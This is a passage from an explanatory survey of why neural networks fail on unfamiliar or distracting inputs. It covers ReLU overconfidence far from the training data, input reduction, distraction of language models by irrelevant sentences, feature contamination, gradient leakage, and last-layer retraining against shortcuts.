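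For one large family of networks, high confidence far from the data is a mathematical consequence of the design. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from ReLU units and linear operations. The argument has four steps:

1. A ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network computes a linear formula, Vx + a. There are finitely many combinations of active units, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own formula.
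2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from zero in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back. Since there are only finitely many, the point must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the difference between the scores of two classes j and k is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), where vₖ is the row of V for class k. Unless the part multiplied by α is exactly zero, the size of the difference grows in proportion to α. If no two rows of V are the same, it is zero only in exceptional directions.
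4. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. As the leading class pulls away from the others, its probability approaches 1.

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the gap is 0.5 at the original input and the constant terms are zero.

| Input multiplied by | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
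| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Scaling up the input adds no evidence for either class, but it turns a weak preference into near certainty. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant, so the network still becomes overconfident, but at a larger input. After division by 10, for example, the gap reaches 5 when the input is 100 times as large. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples, avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues show that these networks spread their confidence almost evenly across the classes far from the data.

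### Why the theorem doesn't cover shortened sentences

Deleting words from a question leaves the vectors of the remaining words unchanged, and each of those vectors comes from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike an image multiplied by 10, the question "did" is unfamiliar because words are missing, not because any number in it is unusually large. Hein and colleagues similarly point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, although networks can still be overconfident within that range.

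The architectures differ too. DrQA and Feng's model for SNLI processed text with LSTMs, which multiply internal signals together and squeeze them into fixed ranges, so these models don't divide the input space into regions with linear formulas. Transformers usually include layer normalization, and Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this bounds the scores computed after it, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. But even if the scores of two classes could differ by at most 5, the model could still be 99.3% confident on a meaningless input.

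The theorem shows that overconfidence needn't come from a complex function. In the table, the label never changes and the scores follow a straight line. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, has the same fault because it can't be confident near the data and uncertain far beyond them. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier explanation of rubbish examples that attributes them to the surprisingly linear behaviour of neural networks. So high confidence on fragments isn't good evidence that the learned function is too complex. The function may be too simple to represent the difference between an ordinary input and a meaningless one.

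### Importance that shifts between deletions

The other cause Feng and colleagues propose is second-order sensitivity. "Sensitivity" here means how much something changes when the input changes slightly, not the number of positions that change a label. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes, which gradient-based importance scores estimate. Second-order sensitivity is how much those scores change.

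One SQuAD paragraph describes a QuickBooks-sponsored contest in which Death Wish Coffee won a free television advertisement. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the algorithm deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important remaining word by leave-one-out scoring. The algorithm then deleted "QuickBooks", the least important word. That made "advertisement" the least important, so it was deleted next.

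This explains how input reduction can end with words that no importance ranking of the full question would have put at the top. Each step deletes the word whose removal does the least harm, but the ranking of the remaining words may then change considerably. Feng and colleagues conclude that a heatmap, which colours each word by its importance, can mislead readers into thinking that the model adds up separate contributions from the words. That is true only of a model that takes a weighted sum.

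A shift in importance doesn't by itself show that a model is irregular, though. In the invented review "a dull, lifeless film", deleting "dull" lowers the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.92, but it raises the importance of "lifeless" from 0.02 to 0.37. "Lifeless" is the only negative word left, so a sensible reader would also rely on it more.

This kind of redundancy makes the surviving word more important, so it can't explain why "advertisement" became less important. Perhaps "QuickBooks" made another answer more likely when "advertisement" wasn't there to counter it, so removing "advertisement" mattered less once "QuickBooks" was gone. The ranking is also relative, so if all the scores were small, a tiny change could move a word from first to last. The example shows that the model's use of one word depended on another, but we'd need the size of the scores to judge how abrupt the change was.

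### Teaching a model to be uncertain

If models are confident about fragments because nothing in training discouraged it, discouraging it should change which fragments survive. Feng and colleagues tested this by rewarding uncertainty, measured by entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the labels. For three labels, entropy is highest (1.10) when each has a probability of one third. It falls to 0.11 when the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

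They ran input reduction on every training example and collected the shortest fragments, x̃. They then continued training each model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to the complete examples, the second rewards uncertainty about the fragments, and λ sets the balance between them. Training alternated between two batches of complete examples and two batches of fragments. The researchers then ran input reduction again on the validation examples and repeated the tests with crowd workers.

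| Task | Model's accuracy on full inputs | Average length of reduced input | Human score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | see below |
| SNLI, entailment | | | 27.66 → 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.66 → 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.60 → 63.90 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

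After the extra training, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in the answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. Another question asked whom the Broncos had beaten in the AFC Championship game. Before the extra training, the model gave the same answer when the question was cut to "Who the defeat the". Afterwards, the reduced question was "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game". The paragraph mentions victories over two teams, so a reader needs the name of the game to choose between them.

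People did better on the new fragments in every case except the neutral pairs, where their accuracy fell slightly. Because longer fragments naturally help, workers also compared them with random deletions of the same length. On SQuAD, the share who preferred the fragments from input reduction rose from 53.70% to 62.75%. On neutral and contradiction pairs, it rose from about 50% to 58.94% and 56.92%. The share only reached an even split for entailment pairs and hardly changed for VQA. The repair was therefore partial. Even on SQuAD, where it worked best, people scored 51.61 on the new fragments, compared with 80.58 on the full questions.

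As a control, Feng and colleagues trained models with fragments of the same lengths, made by deleting words at random. This did not improve accuracy on full inputs or make the inputs left after input reduction longer, so general practice with short inputs was not enough. The models may already have been uncertain about most random fragments, which would have left the extra training little to correct. Or they may have learned to be uncertain about random fragments but not about the unusual ones that input reduction finds.

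Training on random fragments did help in the SNLI experiments by Hase and colleagues, but the search in those experiments also chose among random candidates, so the training resembled the test more closely. In both studies, the benefit depended on training with the kind of fragment used in the test.

Image researchers have found a similar limit. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give evenly spread probabilities on random noise images, but the networks could still be highly confident about images close to those. They got better results by searching around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and training on that, which resembles using input reduction to find the fragments. Rashid and colleagues show on an artificial dataset that training on unfamiliar examples lowers confidence near the data, but that confidence rises again farther out. Their method adds a class for unfamiliar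 inputs whose score grows faster than the other classes' scores, so the protection doesn't depend on having sampled every kind of unfamiliar input.

### Simple on familiar data, unconstrained elsewhere?

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different inputs. A model could follow a simple rule on texts like its training data, while that data did not determine what it should do with fragments. Several of the experiments test this idea.

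If this is correct, researchers should be able to change a model's behaviour on fragments without affecting its ordinary accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that reduced SQuAD questions more than doubled in length, while accuracy on full questions rose by 0.62 points. Hein and colleagues likewise lowered confidence on noise images while keeping about the same accuracy on ordinary ones. These results show that success on the original task didn't determine the behaviour on fragments. They don't prove that the function stayed the same on familiar inputs, since a model can give different answers and still get the same number right.

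We would also expect networks that agree on complete inputs to disagree on fragments. Carter's image experiments fit this, since a second network of the same design recognized only about a quarter of the pixel subsets selected using the first.

However, "unconstrained" is too strong. Gardner's single-word test showed that a model's outputs on fragments depend partly on what it learned from complete sentences. The architecture also constrains these outputs. In Bhattamishra's random-label experiment, the 1,000 training strings did not determine the labels of any other strings, yet the transformers learned a less sensitive function than the LSTMs did. A preference for simple functions may therefore help keep the predicted label the same as the input becomes less familiar.

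The idea also can't explain errors on complete, grammatical sentences, such as BERT's failure on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Here the function was too simple for the task because it didn't use word order. Teaching the model to be uncertain about fragments wouldn't necessarily correct this.

Running the word-swap test proposed earlier before and after entropy training could show whether the training makes DrQA use more of the question. The test replaces "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question about where the team practised. If DrQA answered "Stanford University" to both versions before and after training, the training would have changed its confidence on fragments, but the model would still be ignoring the team's name. If it began to answer the Panthers question correctly, learning to be uncertain about fragments would also have taught it to use more of the complete question.

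## Why do irrelevant inputs still change the answer?

Networks can give the same answer after an important word such as "Broncos" is removed, and they can also respond too much to irrelevant words. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this second problem with arithmetic questions. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

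"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" started with 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, each of which at least one of its prompting methods could solve. It generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and tested a sample of 4,000, mostly on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. With a prompt that showed one worked solution, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the sampled variants. It solved every sampled variant for only 6% of the problems, but this is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 of them.

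An irrelevant number can cause an error without entering the calculation. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With the same kind of prompt, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a prompt that splits the problem into smaller questions, its solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months, and it answered $960.

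Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with these sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones, such as a sentence about someone's shoe size. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned a character from the problem (68.3%) than when it used a new name (76.6%). The size of the irrelevant number mattered less.

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems. The model could therefore usually find the right solution within 20 attempts despite the extra sentence, but a single attempt was less reliable.

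### Distractors and reasoning models

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which could help them notice that a sentence is irrelevant. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with very easy questions. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but one to five distractors separate the opening from the question, either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code.

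With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. With the Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 stayed above 95% with the probability statements, perhaps partly because o3 wrote less. DeepSeek R1 did worst, and with five probability statements its accuracy was 70% in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

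The result for R1 doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the errors. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, so a response may have been long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. When they set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, R1's accuracy didn't decline. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined under both methods, which is better evidence that extra reasoning hurt its performance.

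Distracting remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behaviour of language models lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On the hardest of Shi's problems, longer reasoning barely changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets that cover document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment (for example, whether answers show social bias). They added a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a "hard negative", which is a misleading text that a language model wrote for each question. They filtered out texts that might help with the answer. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

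| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

No model resisted all three kinds of irrelevant input. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the least with random documents (7.6% of its score), and gpt-oss-120b lost the least with hard negatives (30.3%). All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

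The averages exaggerate some of the losses because they are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. The small DeepSeek model appears to lose 64% of its performance with random documents, largely because its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The ordinary average of its 11 scores falls by about 25%. In Lee and colleagues' table, hard negatives reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5, while random documents reduced it to 90.0 and random conversations to 84.0. However, they describe the 33.5-point drop as the effect of random text alone.

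Irrelevant details also substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics problems in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while a small standard model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. The reasoning models were more robust but used about five times as many tokens.

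### How a network learns a feature that predicts nothing

Such errors may come from the way a network builds its features. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network comes to depend on features uncorrelated with the label. The paper begins with an experiment on image networks. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, handles unfamiliar kinds of images unusually well. If other networks fail on these images because they learn poor internal representations, copying CLIP's representations should help.

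The researchers used CLIP's image network as the teacher for a student network with the same architecture but random initial weights. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output vectors, then trained a linear classifier on each network's vectors. On images like the training data, teacher and student performed similarly. On several altered versions of ImageNet, the student closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teacher. It did even worse on wildlife photographs from new locations and on pictures in new artistic styles.

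Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, since any in the teacher's representations should affect both networks similarly. But the student might have learned its own shortcut for reproducing those representations. For example, it could use grass to predict the part of the teacher's vector that stands for a cow. The two networks would then match on ordinary pictures and differ when the cow stood on a beach. The experiment shows that good target representations are not enough to prevent the gap, but it doesn't identify the cause.

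To isolate another cause, they analysed a case without any spurious correlation. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a sum of features, each with its own direction mⱼ at right angles to the others:

x = Σ(core) y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ zⱼ mⱼ

In training, the strengths zⱼ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The label sets the sign of the core features, which are therefore enough to predict it perfectly. It has no effect on the background features. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

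h(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ · x)

Training by SGD changes the input weights wₖ and leaves the output weights aₖ fixed. Contamination then develops in four steps:

1. The random starting weights make some neurons respond slightly more to one class than to the other.
2. Training strengthens this preference, until many neurons are active for nearly every example of one class and almost none of the other.
3. An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, so the examples that leave it inactive don't change its weights. Only its preferred class now affects what it learns.
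4. Every example in that class contains background features with positive strengths. Each update therefore increases the neuron's weights on the background along with its weights on the core.

To see why the nonlinearity matters, suppose a neuron responds more strongly to positive examples, and a background feature has a strength of 0.6 in one positive and one negative example. The table shows how each example changes the neuron's weight on that feature, leaving out constants.

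| | ReLU neuron | Linear neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Negative example | 0 (inactive) | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.6 | 0 |

In the linear network, the pushes from the two classes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that contamination does not occur in linear networks in this setting, but does occur in the ReLU network even with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights during training.

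### What happens when the background changes

The contaminated network's loss still approaches zero on data like its training data, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. But the loss stays large when the background strengths become negative, even though the core features are unchanged.

Suppose the neuron in the example has learned a weight of 1 on both the core and the background feature. In a positive training example with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, its input is 1.4, so it is active. If the background changes to −0.9, the input becomes −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero. It then no longer passes on the evidence from the core feature, even though that feature is as strong as before.

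This differs from a shortcut in what the network learns and in how it fails:

| | Shortcut | Feature contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the irrelevant feature with the label in training | Present | None |
| Use of the feature for fitting the training data | Helps | Unnecessary |
| Effect of changing the feature | Points to the wrong label | Weakens the response to the right evidence |
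| Effect of removing its correlation with the label | Removes the incentive to use it | None, since there is no correlation |

Contamination could therefore occur even in a dataset that met Gardner and colleagues' strict standard, under which no single feature predicts the label.

The proof covers a small network with two classes, but Zhang and colleagues also found contamination in simulations with other activation functions and optimizers. In larger image networks, they found that individual neurons came to respond strongly to only a few classes, as the mechanism requires. They also added red background pixels, uncorrelated with the class, to CIFAR-10 images. Visualizations of a ResNet trained on these images differed clearly in colour from those of one trained on the originals. This suggests that the network had learned something about the red pixels, but not that they changed its predictions.

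### Noise on a letter and noise on a digit

Standard networks learn to discount irrelevant inputs to some extent. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) divide an image into a *signal*, the smallest part that contains everything informative about the label, and a *distractor*, the rest. In a perfectly balanced set of cat and dog photographs, the animal would be the signal and the background the distractor. Some datasets have no distractor, because every part of the image helps to predict some class.

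Srinivas and colleagues controlled both the relevant and irrelevant parts of each image by adding the letter "A" to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Only the digit determined the label. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. A standard ResNet18's output changed less with noise on the letter than with noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for a network with adversarial training, which alters each training image, within a small limit, to make the network's error as large as possible.

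This is consistent with feature contamination. The experiment measures relative sensitivity, so the standard network could be less sensitive to the letter than to the digit and still be affected by the letter. Adding noise to a familiar letter also changes the input less than replacing the background with one that never occurred in training.

Too much robust training can make a network insensitive to the evidence it needs as well as to irrelevant inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, moderate robust training made networks less sensitive to changes that don't resemble natural variation between images. Stronger training also made them less sensitive to natural variation, and accuracy fell steeply.

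### When gradients highlight the wrong part

A gradient can make a network appear to use irrelevant inputs when it doesn't. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lines. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

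Standard networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the researchers trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. In what Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*, the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, even when its position varied.

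They also ranked the pixels of ordinary photographs by the size of the gradient, then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the highest-ranked ones whenever they kept less than 40% of the image. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels generally did better. The new networks may have learned partly from the positions of the kept pixels, a kind of leakage that Rong and colleagues found. The two-block test avoids this problem because it needs no retraining.

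Shah and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified version of their data, an ideal one-hidden-layer ReLU network can have gradients of equal size everywhere the signal might appear and zero gradient in places that only ever contain noise. Zhang's network, by contrast, picks up irrelevant features. The difference probably comes from the data, since Shah's noise averages zero, while Zhang's background features are always positive in training and so push the weights in one direction.

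A large gradient on an irrelevant sentence is therefore poor evidence that the sentence changed a language model's answer. Comparing the model's answers to the same problem with and without the sentence, as Shi does, gives more direct evidence.

### Explanations for distraction in language models

None of these experiments shows that feature contamination causes distraction in language models. Zhang and colleagues tested artificial data and image networks, and the distractor studies did not look for neurons that combine relevant and irrelevant features. Contamination may even be weaker in language models. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that training on very diverse data keeps irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, which would reduce the damage.

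A simpler explanation is that models learn to expect every detail of a problem to matter. Shi and colleagues note that most benchmarks, like school exams, include only the information a solver needs. Using every number therefore works on familiar problems but fails when someone adds an irrelevant one. If so, distraction is a case of shortcut learning rather than contamination. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults less accurate.

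Several results fit this explanation. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models repeatedly tried to use all the information in the prompt. They also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it sixteen examples with real grades largely corrected this. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training models on problems with strong distractors improved their accuracy, including on problems unlike those in training.

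But expectation probably isn't the whole cause, because telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of its lost accuracy. When Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with random conversations as distractors, a prompting fix slightly lowered its score, from 34.8 to 32.6. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors reduced the score to 21.7, which they attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. Reinforcement learning raised it to 39.2, or to 40.8 with an extra reward for finding the helpful information. Some of that gain may have come simply from more training.

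Familiar wording can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1, but models often treated the question as the birthday paradox. Adding distractors made o3 *more* accurate when the researchers controlled its reasoning effort, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognize. This suggests that o3 was applying a memorized solution, which is again closer to a shortcut than to contamination.

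Irrelevant text may also interfere with the computation even when it doesn't seem relevant. Lee and colleagues found that models gave disproportionate attention to distractor tokens, especially when they answered wrongly, but this doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that irrelevant sentences, and even random tokens, slightly lowered the score of the correct next word in every model tested except an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The effect of random tokens is hard to explain by an expectation that every fact matters. Contamination could explain it, but so could any other mechanism that lets unrelated tokens affect the output.

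## Is the neglected information missing inside the model, or present and unused?

BERT labels "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge", although the input shows who called whom. Training may never have given the network an internal representation of who did what, or the network may represent it but give it too little weight relative to the words the two sentences share.

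One way to tell these cases apart is to keep the network's internal features fixed and change only how its final layer combines them. If the network then gets the difficult examples right, the features already contained the information. If it still fails, the result is as ambiguous as a failed probe. As with probes, success doesn't show that the original network used the information; establishing that requires an intervention inside the network.

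### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran the first kind of test on image and text classifiers. The lower layers of such a network turn an input into a vector of features, h, and the last layer gives each class k the score

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

In an invented example, a model classifies birds using a weighted sum of two features. The first is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, the second is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a positive sum means "waterbird". With a weight of 3 on the background and 1 on the bird, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the model misclassifies it. If the weights are 1 and 3, the same features give −1 + 3 = 2, and the model classifies the bird correctly.

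Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way on data that contain a shortcut.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, for example with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

The experiments used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, only 1% of which show blond men, and CivilComments contains online comments.

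| Task and shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Mean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour: gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments, toxicity: mentions of identity groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Mean accuracy fell because it mostly reflects the common groups, for which the shortcut works. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4, 88.9, 77.7 and 69.9% on the same four tasks. Retraining every layer therefore brought little or no further benefit, except perhaps on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that standard training had already produced good features for the intended task and that the problem was mainly in the last layer's weights.

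A simpler experiment supports this for Waterbirds. A network trained on a version in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on its worst group. When the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network scored 94.0% without retraining. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds. To rule out pretraining as the explanation, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. The bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. Yet a new linear classifier could identify the bottom digit or item of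 clothing from their frozen features with high accuracy.

"Present and unused" describes these networks better than it describes the ordinary Waterbirds network. The ordinary network used the bird, but the background often outweighed it. A network that used only the background would misclassify almost every mismatched bird, whereas the ordinary network classified about three quarters of its worst group correctly. Its class scores were also close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

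### What happens to the shortcut's own features

Last-layer retraining doesn't change the lower layers, so the features that respond to the shortcut remain. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) examined these features neuron by neuron in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. In ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs and one of several they used, a coloured calibration patch appears in 47% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. For the test, the researchers inserted patches into malignant images.

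They used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to highlight the part of an image that each neuron in the next-to-last layer responds to. A neuron's spurious score is then

sᵢ = average over images of (highlighted area inside the cue ÷ total highlighted area)

In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the scores on ISIC ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded mainly to the patch and others mainly to the lesion, while those in between switched between the two from image to image. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had lower scores and no clear group of patch neurons.

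| Network, tested on ISIC | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 71% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, 48% of the network pruned with PruSC | 73% | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16% | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer retrained | 76% | 0.26 |

The PruSC method searches the trained network for a part that relies less on shortcuts. It halved the average score, while retraining the last layer hardly changed it. ResNet-18 was about equally accurate with either method. Le and colleagues conclude that last-layer retraining works by combining the neurons differently and doesn't remove what the network learned about the shortcut.

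The second part of that conclusion is almost guaranteed, since the method never changes the features. It also doesn't imply that the retrained network relies on the patch as much as before, because the average score ignores the size and sign of each neuron's weight in the last layer, and two neurons that both respond to the patch can cancel each other out. Grad-CAM may also highlight areas that don't affect a neuron much, as gradients do in Shah's two-block images.

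Deleting the shortcut's features can also do damage. Le and colleagues pruned connections throughout ResNet-18 to remove its response to the patch. This made its overall accuracy nearly the same with and without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant images without one fell from 57% to about 49%. Evidently, some of the connections that detected the patch also helped to recognize cancer.

Other debiasing methods retrain the whole network, which might be expected to remove the shortcut from its features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the opposite usually happens. They tested BERT with methods that first train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then make the main model pay less attention to the examples that the weak model finds easy. One of these, debiased focal loss, multiplies the usual loss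 by a weight:

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.25 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if it gives 0.9.

The researchers then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut itself, for instance whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They report accuracy and compression. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without the model's features, divided by the number needed with them. The last column gives accuracy on HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails.

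| BERT model | Probe accuracy | Compression | HANS pairs where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 93.6 | 4.8 | 75.3 |

The debiased model followed the overlap rule much less often, but overlap was easier to detect from its features. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ made overlap even easier to detect. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to encode it more clearly. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and on SNLI two debiased models encoded overlap no more clearly than the ordinary one.

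*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern for every debiasing method it tested except its own, which made several shortcuts harder to extract. Debiasing therefore commonly makes shortcuts easier to extract, but this is avoidable. It may also be useful, because a model may need to detect that sentences overlap before it can treat them more carefully. Either way, the probe's accuracy rose here while the model's reliance on overlap fell.

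### An actor's name against the rest of the review

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) reports an experiment that intervened directly on the network. The researchers put two actors' names into film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment. One name (the "good" actor) appeared only in positive reviews and the other (the "bad" actor) only in negative ones. When the names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original name to 54.3% with the bad actor's. When they appeared in 1%, the model misclassified nearly every review containing the name associated with the opposite sentiment.

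To find out which parts of the network carried the effect, the researchers used path patching:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the bad actor's name.
2. Run it again with a neutral name of the same length, and save the output of every component.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the scores for "positive" and "negative" move. A large shift means that the component was passing on the name's influence.

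The largest shifts came from three attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and these three copied it from the name to the final position, where GPT-2 predicts the label. Patching the route through these heads into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the harm from the bad actor's name on positive reviews and 69% of its benefit on negative ones.

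Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations at the name can't reflect the rest of the review, yet they already favour a label. But the heads act near the end of the computation, at a position that has access to the whole text. It may be more accurate to say that the name produces a signal for one label early and the model later gives that signal too much weight.

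Head-based Token Attribution, the method they developed from this finding, measures each token's vote. It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label and gives token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW)

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is a head's attention from the final position to the token, xᵢ is the token's vector, and W turns that vector into what the head would copy. LD is the resulting difference between the scores of the two labels. In an invented example, a surname with an attention of 0.5 and an LD of 4 contributes 2.0, while the word "dozed", with an attention of 0.05 and an LD of 3, contributes 0.15.

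The method separated the planted names from neutral ones more clearly than LIME did, and it needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. It may be less reliable for other shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a model that processes a sentence properly may store the result at the full stop, and the method would then highlight the full stop.

Finally, they disabled the selected heads without retraining the model.

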